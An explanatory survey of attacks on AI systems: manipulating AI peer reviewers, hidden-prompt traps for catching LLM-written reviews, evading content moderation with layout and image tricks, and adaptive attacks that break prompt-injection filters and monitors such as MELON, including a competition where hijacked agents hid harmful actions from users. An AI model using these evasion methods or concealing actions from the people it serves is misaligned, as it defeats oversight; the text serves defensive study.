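Authors may be able to manipulate AI reviewers without hiding any text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) rewrote only the visible abstracts of papers, without changing their scientific content. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time and raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper. A scan for hidden text would find nothing, and the changes would look like ordinary editing to a human reader.

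### Organisers set a trap

In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF for a model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF normally would not see the instruction. This is close to the neutral trap Lin had described, since the phrases neither helped nor harmed the paper.

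The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Someone checked each one by hand, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 flagged reviewers who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

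The organisers said only that a flagged reviewer had used a language model at some point, which was enough to break the agreement. A flag did not show that the model had written the whole review or that the review was bad.

### The chance of a false match

A wrong flag could cost a reviewer and several co-authors their paper, so the organisers needed a very low error rate. A dictionary of $N=170{,}000$ phrases contains $N(N-1)/2$, or about 14.4 billion, different pairs. If a reviewer who used no model happens to write $m$ phrases from the dictionary, the probability that they include both of the paper's assigned phrases is

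$$\frac{m(m-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For a review with eight dictionary phrases, the chance of a false match is about one in 516 million. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of reviews under the ban at roughly 53,000. If each contained eight dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match among them would be about 0.0001, which matches the organisers' figure. If each paper had only one assigned phrase, the same reviews would produce two or three false matches on average.

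The calculation assumes that the organisers chose the phrases at random and that their choice did not affect what an honest reviewer wrote. It does not assume that the phrases are rare or that people write differently from models. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text do depend on differences in writing style, so they can repeatedly flag someone who writes like a model. If all 53,000 reviews were honest, even a 1% false positive rate would result in about 530 being wrongly flagged.

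The calculation doesn't account for the error that could arise if a reviewer saw the hidden instruction, mistook it for a genuine request from the conference and added the phrases by hand. The manual check might not catch this if the review didn't mention the instruction.

ICML based its scheme on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which shows how to limit the risk of false accusations across many reviews. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. Suppose a conference has 10,000 reviews, hides one of 110,000 invented citations in each paper, and accepts a 1% risk of making any false accusation. Each review may then carry a risk of at most one in a million. But an honest review containing a single citation from the list has a one in 110,000 chance of matching, which exceeds that limit, so the test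 could never flag anyone.

Rao and colleagues instead count how many dictionary phrases appear in all the reviews together, before checking which phrases belong to which paper. If review $i$ contains $x_i$ of them and the dictionary has $N$ entries, then

$$P(\text{at least one false flag})\le\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$$

If 500 of the 10,000 reviews contain one listed citation each and the rest contain none, the risk is at most 500/110,000, or about 0.45%. The conference can then flag every match. If the total is above the limit, the method drops the reviews or phrases that add most to it until the limit is met. For a scheme like ICML's, each pair of phrases counts as one dictionary entry.

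In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on 38,050 human-written conference reviews from 2021 and 2024 and found no false positives.

### Reviewers who suspect a trap

These guarantees limit false accusations but not the number of violations the organisers miss. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap is easy to get around, especially once people know about it, and that it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. A reviewer who suspects hidden text can look for it and remove it, or rewrite the model's answer. The trap may therefore catch only "the most egregious and careless" cases, in which someone uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the review form.

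Models sometimes left out the phrases, but this was a smaller problem. In the organisers' tests, most models included them more than 80% of the time. At 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would correspond to only about 1,000 reviews that people had copied from a model without noticing the hidden instructions.

Many more reviewers seem to have broken the ban than the organisers caught. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model. The survey excluded the roughly 5% of reviewers under the ban whom the organisers had already caught. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share could be higher or lower.

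Some of these people did not evade the trap, because their use of AI would never have triggered it. The trap detects copied text much better than it detects AI use. Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar of a finished review, for example, need not upload the paper containing the hidden instructions. Among reviewers allowed to use models for some tasks, 91.5% of survey respondents had done so, but the same test flagged only about 2.9% of that group's reviews.

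Some survey respondents called the method "already obsolete", partly because newer models can get around it. A model that ignores all hidden instructions would protect a conference from authors who hide requests for praise in their papers, but it would also ignore the organisers' hidden phrases. As developers make models safer in this way, the method will gradually stop working.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

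NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions in its 2026 review process. Its rules forbid reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because that would breach confidentiality, but let them use chatbots for background research. Several reviewers objected publicly, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

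Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust that peer review depends on. The trap could also harm authors. Auer converted a paper to a Word document, which made the hidden instruction visible, and initially rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading about the practice online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers.

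Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own. Atito called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers.

Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, defended it as feasible and said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". In Shah's view, people were tired of colleagues who paste in AI-generated reviews without any effort. The results at ICML support the claim that there are many such reviews, but they don't show whether catching some of them is worth the loss of trust.

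Atito's observation also raises a statistical question. The NeurIPS phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. That would not matter if the organisers had drawn each paper's phrases at random from a large dictionary. If every paper carried the same phrases, however, the ICML calculation would not apply, and an honest reviewer who writes conventionally could match them. The organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective, so reviewers could not check how well it protected them from false accusations.

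### What journals and conferences allow

Some venues now have explicit rules against authors' hidden instructions. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy classifies such instructions as research misconduct. Lin prefers to call them a questionable research practice, a less serious category, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

Rules for reviewers vary much more. Lin found that, as of July 2025, the publishers Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) requires reviewers of position papers, which argue for a point of view, to commit to not writing reviews with AI, but has a different policy for its main programme. Another AI conference, AAAI, itself provides an AI-generated review of every paper, without a score, alongside the human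 reviews.

At ICML, the choice of policy made little difference to the acceptance rate. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 papers whose authors had accepted either policy and moved them to the stricter one. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive policy. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment measures the effect of announcing a ban, not of eliminating AI from reviews.

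Many survey respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews instead of policing how they wrote them. Respondents also repeatedly proposed that the conference supply an approved model and log its use. Organisers could then see what reviewers had asked it without hiding anything in the papers, although a reviewer could still use a different model in private.

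## Harmful text that people can read and moderation software misses

Someone who sends a threat or an advertisement needs a person to read it but wants the software that screens it not to recognise it. This is the reverse of hiding an instruction in white text, where the attacker wants software to process the text and people to overlook it.

### Advertisements in pictures

Email spammers were early users of this approach. Once filters could recognise spam by its words, spammers put the words into pictures, which email programs displayed but text filters could not read, according to *Trends in Combating Image Spam E-mails* (2012). Filter developers added optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text. Spammers then distorted the letters or added noisy backgrounds so that people could still read the words but OCR often could not.

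*Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection* (2022) describes two other variants. Some spammers cut a picture into pieces that fit together on the screen. Others changed pixels at random in each copy. This barely affected how the picture looked but gave each copy a new hash, a digital fingerprint that software can use to recognise a known file.

*Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes OCR as only partly effective and discusses a second kind of filter, which measures simple properties of an image without reading its text. Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, recount a 2007 proposal by Biggio and others to treat distorted text as evidence of spam. Distortion can help identify spam because honest advertisers have little reason to make text hard for software to read.

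Spammers who make such a content-constrained input must keep the text readable to the recipient. "Imperceptible to humans" is the wrong constraint, because an advertisement that nobody can perceive earns nothing. There is also no original to measure a distance from, since spammers make the picture from scratch, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

Legibility is harder to measure than a change in pixels. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) notes that legibility depends partly on context and the reader's background knowledge, and gives examples of Twitter users altering words to get past the platform's filters. The researchers trained models to predict people's judgements of legibility. A model that processed only the text's bytes did about as well as the others, so software may not need an image of the text to estimate whether people can read it.

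The recipient's attitude also matters. Gilmer and colleagues contrast the viewers of a pirated boxing match, who are on the attacker's side, with neutral people who see intimate pictures posted to harass a victim. The reader of a threat may be its target. Neutral readers and targets can report the message, which gives a platform a second chance to catch it, but only after it has reached someone.

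### Threats inside hotel reviews

Spammers hid words from text filters by turning them into pictures. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps the message as text. It places harmful words in a harmless passage and uses layout and emphasis to make them stand out. In a harmless made-up example, the words "you", "owe", "me" and "lunch" might stand out in a 60-word hotel review. A person would immediately read "you owe me lunch", while a program that processes the words in order would receive a review with a few odd words in it.

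The researchers created 108 designs by varying how they divided and emphasised the harmful words and where they placed them. They then tested how easily people could read the designs in a user study. In the first round, 120 participants compared pairs of passages that contained the same harmful sentence in different designs, and said which design made the sentence easier to recognise. The 21 best designs went on to a second round.

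In that round, 250 people looked at 21 passages each on their phones and typed any harmful words they found. The typed answers showed that some participants who claimed to recognise the whole message had found only a word or two, while others who claimed partial recognition reproduced all of it. After the researchers corrected for this, recognition averaged 80% and ranged from 72% to 92%, depending on the design. They kept the ten designs that at least 80% of participants had recognised.

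They then tested moderation systems on short harmful sentences in five categories: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the categories for six of the systems. The attacker had one attempt per sentence and used the design that people recognised most often (92%).

| System | Plain harmful sentence | Same sentence set into a review |
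|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Google's Perspective API | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

Older attacks that misspell or replace words evaded detection much less often: between 5% and 63% of the time across thirteen systems, and at most 10% of the time against GPT-4o.

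When the attacker could try up to three designs per sentence, detection fell below 1% on all thirteen systems, while human recognition was above 86% (Yang and colleagues). The 86% is the recognition rate for the least readable design the attacker might use. It comes from the user study, so it describes the designs in general, not the particular messages that evaded detection.

Repeated attempts alone could explain much of the drop in detection. If a system detects a share $d$ of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will detect all three with probability $d^3$. For the highest rate in the table, 16.7%, that is about 0.5%. The researchers found that later attempts often succeeded where earlier ones had failed, and suggest that different designs exploit different weaknesses. A platform could look for accounts with repeated flags, but most of these systems would flag so few attempts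 that few accounts would be flagged more than once.

The researchers separately tested four smaller classifiers, which recognised only 60% to 69% of the plain sentences but detected 12% to 16% of the disguised ones in the three-attempt test. The near-zero results therefore do not apply to every kind of moderation software. Several of the general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, are also old, and newer ones might do better.

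### What the software receives

A moderation model normally receives a comment as a sequence of tokens. The sequence doesn't record where each word appears on the screen, which depends on display width and type size. It also omits colour and bold type unless the platform passes on the formatting codes. People use these cues to pick out the message. Without them, the model has to detect that a few words separated by ordinary praise would form a threat if read together.

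This explains why a person can do something the model can't, but it may not fully explain the results. When Yang and colleagues mixed harmful words into harmless text, about 70% of the passages got past Perspective without emphasis and 99% did with it. Adding emphasis could not have changed Perspective's output if the system had received only the plain text. The emphasis may have reached it as formatting codes or unusual characters that interfered with its scoring, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

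The harmless words can't be the whole explanation either. When less of the review was left in, the passages became more similar to openly harmful text in a language model's internal representation, yet the evasion rate against Perspective and Azure stayed at about 92% or higher at every ratio of harmless to harmful text. If the encoding of the emphasis caused part of the failure, developers could fix that part by converting each post to plain characters before checking it, but the scattered words would remain a problem.

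### Would ordinary readers notice?

The participants knew that the study was about harmful language, and every passage in the second round contained some, so after a few passages they would have had good reason to keep looking for it. The researchers also excluded people who consistently answered within two or three seconds, although someone scrolling through comments may spend no longer than that on each. Yang and colleagues accept that their recognition rates describe informed and attentive readers.

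Two further checks used only harmless text. Participants wrongly reported harmful content in 2.7% of 2,440 judgements in one and 3.4% of 2,500 in the other. So the warning rarely, if ever, made people imagine threats, but it may still have made them better at finding real ones.

An attacker may not need such high recognition rates, though. If 10,000 people see a comment and a fifth of them notice the message, it has reached 2,000 people. But a threat aimed at one person fails if that person doesn't notice it.

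The choice of harmless text probably helped the attack. All of it came from reviews that gave the highest possible rating to hotels, restaurants, films, music and other products, and such enthusiastic praise is very unlike a threat. A moderation model might react differently to a few violent words in a heated political argument, but readers might also find the message harder to pick out there, so it is hard to predict whether the attack would work better or worse.

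Yang and colleagues sent their passages directly to moderation services and models and did not post them on live platforms. They checked five platforms and found that each supports different kinds of formatting. When the attack did not use one kind that some platforms lack, it still evaded up to 100% of checks within three attempts, using designs that at least 84% of people had recognised. Fewer designs are possible on a platform that strips all formatting. Yang and colleagues report that about 80% of people still recognised one of these, but do not report how often moderation detected it.

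### Reading the text as a picture

A platform could turn each post into a picture and check the picture, as Microsoft's email filter can do with messages. *Bad Characters* recommended this as a general defence against invisible characters and look-alike letters.

Whether this would help against emphasised words depends on how the software reads the picture. OCR turns it back into a sequence of words and usually discards the colour and emphasis, so the threat would still be scattered through the review. To use those cues, a model has to judge the picture itself. Yang and colleagues did not test either approach. They recommend training moderation models to handle such changes in layout and style, and warn that instructions in a prompt are unreliable. Customers of a commercial service usually can't retrain its model, so they would have to wait for the vendor to do it.

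Hossary and Tomasin tested a spam filter that displays each email as the recipient would see it, reads the words in that picture with OCR and separately classifies the picture itself. OCR improved five of six simple text classifiers by 1 to 16 percentage points. The full system, which combines two text classifiers with the picture classifier, classified 98.3% of emails correctly.

The comparison favours OCR somewhat, because the classifiers without it worked on the email's raw code. Some of the improvement might come from removing the code, which takes far less computation than turning the email into a picture. The researchers also added visual tricks to only a few of the roughly 7,800 emails, so the 98.3% mostly reflects ordinary spam.

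The reported figures are 1.2% for false positives and 0.5% for missed spam. These add up to the 1.7% of emails that the system got wrong, so both seem to be shares of all emails. About half the emails were harmless, so the system would have wrongly flagged roughly 2.3% of those. A platform with millions of harmless posts a day could not remove everything such a filter flagged.

Choices made in creating the pictures can also cause errors. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) explain that many models require a picture of fixed size, so the developer has to choose a font and cut long texts into pieces. A cut through the middle of a word can make it unreadable to the model. Social media posts are harder still to picture accurately, because their lines break in different places on a phone and a laptop. Words that line up on one screen may not line up on another, and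 a single picture shows only one layout.

A check that needs less computation might catch some of these messages. A platform that displays bold or coloured text already has the formatting codes, so it could collect the emphasised words and check them as a separate message. In the hotel review, the moderation model would then receive "you owe me lunch" on its own. This check would miss messages that depend only on position, and an attacker could emphasise some harmless words too, though that would make the message harder for people to read.

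### Attacks on software that reads pictures

Reading posts as pictures exposes a platform to attacks on image models. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song, 2018) altered a small fraction of a picture's pixels and made a popular OCR program read a word as its opposite, even after the picture was printed and scanned. The attacker must control the pixels, which is possible when uploading a picture but not when typing a post that the platform converts into a picture.

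Boucher and colleagues showed that an attacker can get abusive text past moderation software just by typing. They added as many as five small marks, similar to accents, to the letters of a comment. The platform in their experiment turned the comment into a picture, read it with OCR and passed the result to a classifier for abusive language. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to bring it below 50%. In a survey of 194 people, at least 93% correctly judged whether each of six comments was abusive when the software had got it wrong.

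These readers could see the marks, so the attack is not imperceptible, but they still understood the text. Boucher and colleagues found that a developer can block this attack completely by deleting such marks before turning the text into a picture. For languages in which the marks carry meaning, the researchers suggest training the model on altered text instead, though this could teach it to find words that people can no longer read.

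Newer OCR doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AIRRI* (Salaun, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) distorts coursework so that students can read it but can't easily use software to copy it into a chatbot. On university assignments, the distortions raised the share of wrong characters from 2% to 100% for an older OCR program, but only from 31% to 48% for a newer one. On a set of school reading passages, the newer program's share rose from 1% to 90%, while the older one's reached 39%.

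People already use such methods on social media. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) had annotators examine 5,000 pictures from four platforms, and they found 240 harmful ones that someone had deliberately altered to get past moderation. In nearly half of these, the user had scribbled over the text. The researchers reproduced 21 kinds of alteration, tested them on five commercial moderation services and a research model, and found error rates of up to 100%. Retraining the research model on altered examples cut its error rate from 100% to 6%, but the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind.

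A picture can also contain a message without any separate text. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make ordinary scenes whose shapes and shadows form a slur or a hate symbol. Three members of the team judged that 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures contained the intended message. It was obvious in 1,031 of these and became clear in the rest when they blurred or shrank the picture. The best of six moderation classifiers detected 21% of the slurs and 25% of the symbols. None of nine models that process both pictures and text detected more than about 10%.

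The illusion only partly explains why the software missed harmful text. When the researchers displayed 23 slurs plainly, with no scene around them, two commercial services detected none, and the best classifier detected 16. Some of the software apparently didn't read words in pictures at all, so a platform that relied on it to check pictures of posts would miss even undisguised abuse.

Blurring the hidden-message pictures and then increasing the contrast made detection much more accurate, because this removes the fine detail that the models otherwise focus on. A platform would still have to check the original pictures, since blurring can make small print unreadable.

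## What red-teaming looks for and what it misses

To find such weaknesses before attackers do, developers can red-team a system, which means trying to make it fail as an attacker would. They can't try every input. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible texts of just 50 tokens. Testers therefore concentrate on the kinds of attack they expect, and a system that passes may still be vulnerable to other kinds.

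### People and programs try different attacks

Human testers usually write in sentences, inventing a story, claiming to have a good reason, or returning to a request after the model has refused it. Few people would think of typing 20 unrelated word fragments and brackets, so a purely human team would probably have missed the gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues found by automated search. Automated suites tend to miss attacks that develop over a conversation, because many send a stored list of known attacks, or run a standard search for a suffix, and score the model's first answer.

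Programs were clearly better than people at attacking image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this changed with language models. A program attacking an image classifier can aim directly for a wrong label, but no formula defines a "harmful answer", and searching through separate tokens does little better than random guessing. People can use invented characters, long conversations and social pressure, which are hard to turn into a goal that a program can optimise.

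*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared human attackers with automated attacks. People who could talk to a model over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, against defences reported to hold automated attacks to single-digit success rates. The automated attacks had only one turn, so the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns. A program that could hold a conversation might have closed part of the gap.

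Later results suggest that conversation matters a lot even when no person is involved. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two automated tests of whether AI agents will help a malicious user. In one, the testers placed the agent at a prepared decision point and scored its next message. In the other, a language model played the user for up to 15 turns, starting with a legitimate task and adapting its requests to the agent's answers. The table gives harmful compliance rates for five of the 13 models.

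| Model | Prepared decision point | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6% | 52.7% |

The first test makes all five models look safe. The second used different scenarios and stricter scoring, in which a single useful step towards the harmful goal could count against a model even if it refused later. Conversation may therefore not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who ran only the first test could not have told DeepSeek V4 Flash from its much more resistant successor.

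A low success rate is also hard to interpret because the attack may have been weak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that worked for images. Testers removed the limit on how much the attacker could change an image. Any defence should then have failed, because the attacker could substitute a different picture, so if a defence still seemed to hold, the test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so the check is of little use for them. Schwinn and colleagues think current automated attacks make models look more robust than they are. They cite Andriushchenko and others, who reached nearly 100% success by starting an automated search from human-written prompts.

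*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, reports that simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as ones that need access to a model's gradients. The team used automation to test more widely but considered human judgement essential. One of its examples was an outdated software component in a video-processing application, a weakness that no collection of prompts would have revealed. The paper describes the team's experience and doesn't compare the methods under equal conditions.

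### Lists of known attacks

An automated suite can only test for the kinds of attack on its list. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public collections of prompt injections into one with 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and classified thousands of them by how the text gets a model to obey. Widely used tests for AI agents covered only some of these techniques. In an earlier competition, LLMail-Inject, participants who could adapt their attacks favoured techniques that are rare in these tests. Slightly rewording the attacks on a list would not necessarily fill such gaps, because the new versions stay close to the old ones.

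Whether an attack works on other models also depends on which model it was first used against. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them on all 13 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded on Opus.

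The researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and reserved the more powerful ones for developers and government institutes. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers, but a company that tested one of those closed models with only the published attacks should expect a success rate near zero, even though people had broken every model in the competition.

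### How ten image detectors failed

The same problem affects tests of detectors, because designers often build a detector around the attacks they already have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Some used a second network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Others looked for unusual statistics, or checked whether the classifier's answer changed when they blurred the image or randomly switched off parts of the network. The original tests had mostly used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

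One method for detecting manipulated images looked for changes in directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. It worked on handwritten digits because the attacks had altered pixels at the border, which is almost always blank in those images. Photographs have no blank border, and this sign of an attack disappeared when the method was tried on them. The detector relied on a peculiarity of one data set, and an attacker who knew this could evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

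Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods by including the detector in the attack. Where the detector was a network, they treated "detected" as one more class. If $Z_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, and $D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags a picture, the new class gets the score

$$Z_{\text{detected}}(x)=(D(x)+1)\,\max_i Z_i(x)$$

"Detected" has the highest score whenever the detector flags the picture, as long as the largest ordinary score is positive. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack on the combined system, aiming for a wrong class other than "detected". If the attack succeeds, the classifier mislabels the picture and the detector doesn't flag it.

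Carlini and Wagner attacked the other detectors by penalising whatever each one measured, much as Jain and colleagues later did with perplexity. Randomly switching off parts of the network held up best, because it forced the attacker to make larger changes. Most of the signs that researchers had taken for general properties of adversarial pictures turned out to be specific to particular attack programs.

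### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector's advantage over a robust classifier is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out the right answer.

Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector attached. It returns either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$. Suppose that $f$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a picture $x$ with true label $y$. This means that it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and that for every altered picture within the distance, it either gives the right label or rejects:

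$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

One can use $f$ to build a classifier $g$ that never rejects anything in this situation. Given a picture $z$, the new classifier returns $f(z)$ if $f$ accepts $z$. Otherwise it searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ until it finds one that $f$ accepts, and returns the label $f$ gives that picture.

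Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $z$. If $f$ accepts $z$, the label is right, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $z$, the search will find a picture that $f$ accepts, because $f$ accepts $x$, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$. The search may find a different picture $z'$ first, but $z'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$, so $f$ must have given it the label $y$, and $g$ is correct in both cases.

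For example, if a detector is robust for 90% of pictures against changes of up to 8/255, this implies that a classifier exists that is right on at least 90% of pictures after changes of up to 4/255. Tramèr used this to check the claims for more than a dozen published detectors. Most of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built, which suggested that the tests of those detectors had been too weak.

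The word "nearly" is there because the classifier protects against changes only half as large, and because its search through every nearby picture would take an impossible amount of computation. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. It does show that a robust detector needs at least as much training data as the classifier, since $g$ uses only what $f$ has learned.

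The argument also requires an original picture and a measure of distance from it, so it doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, which have no original to stay close to. The evidence on jailbreak defences comes from trying to break them.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually after testing against fixed lists of attacks or standard searches that ignored the defence.

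In each automated attack, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, and a second model rated each result from 1 to 10. In another, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its own successes, using 32 separate sessions of five attempts for each test case. A third version followed gradients, as the original suffix search did. It was the least dependable, and the researchers used it on only one defence.

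| How the defence works | Success of the adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 76% for MELON |

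Known, fixed attacks succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The filters failed partly because of what their designers expected an injection to look like. Three of the four were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked harmless and contained no open attempt to override the user. Some resembled a routine note about company procedure. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters could not catch such texts without flagging many more harmless ones. The suffix attacks that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to a perplexity filter similarly succeeded by resembling text the filter had to allow.

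Attacks on the MELON defence succeed more often when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Without knowing this, the search reached a 76% success rate because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. With a full description of MELON, it reached 95%.

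The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected group of test cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The organisers didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. The result compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the search. But a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed nearly a third of the cases that people could break.

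### Attackers who do not adapt

These results assume a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Defenders can reply that most attackers copy attacks from the internet, and that stopping them is worthwhile. Alon and Kamfonas made a similar argument for the perplexity filter, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to add and will block some unsophisticated attacks.

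How far this reply goes depends on how many attackers adapt. If a share $a$ of them do, known attacks succeed at rate $s$ and adapted ones at rate $t$, the overall success rate is

$$(1-a)\,s+a\,t$$

With $s$ at 1% and $t$ at 95%, roughly the figures for Spotlighting, the overall attack success rate is 1.9% if one attacker in 100 adapts and 10.4% if one in ten does. $a$ can rise quickly once someone publishes an adapted attack, because others can then use it without any skill. Some attacks need no adapting, such as the publicly shared role-play prompts that passed every perplexity threshold in the 2026 audit.

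A defence can also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. In one scenario of the human competition, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON added. An attacker would need about nine attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. With MELON, the success rate fell on five of the six models tested in that scenario, but rose slightly on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

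PromptGuard showed no such benefit. In its scenario, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter can't make an attack more persuasive, so the participants or their methods probably differed between the two conditions. Such differences could also explain some of MELON's improvement.

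Whether needing 250 attempts would deter an attacker depends on what the attacker risks by failing. A jailbreaker might lose an account after a run of flagged prompts. Someone who sends 250 emails to a single company risks an employee reading one. This attacker also gets much less feedback than the competitors did, because they can't see the assistant's reasoning and actions from outside the company.

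An attacker who doesn't care which company they fool is in a stronger position. At a success rate of 0.4%, sending one email to each of 10,000 assistants would still mislead about 40 of them, compared with about 1,110 at 11.1%. That would be a large improvement for spam, but 40 is still far too many if each success leaks a customer database. Making attacks harder is therefore most useful where failures are visible, attacks are hard to reuse and a single success does limited damage.

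### A competition that required hidden effects

Most tests count an attack as successful once the system has done something harmful. A competition held in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, generally also required the agent's final answer to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, and success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

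Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks. Seven used only the check on the action, so attacks in those scenarios could count even if the answer revealed them.

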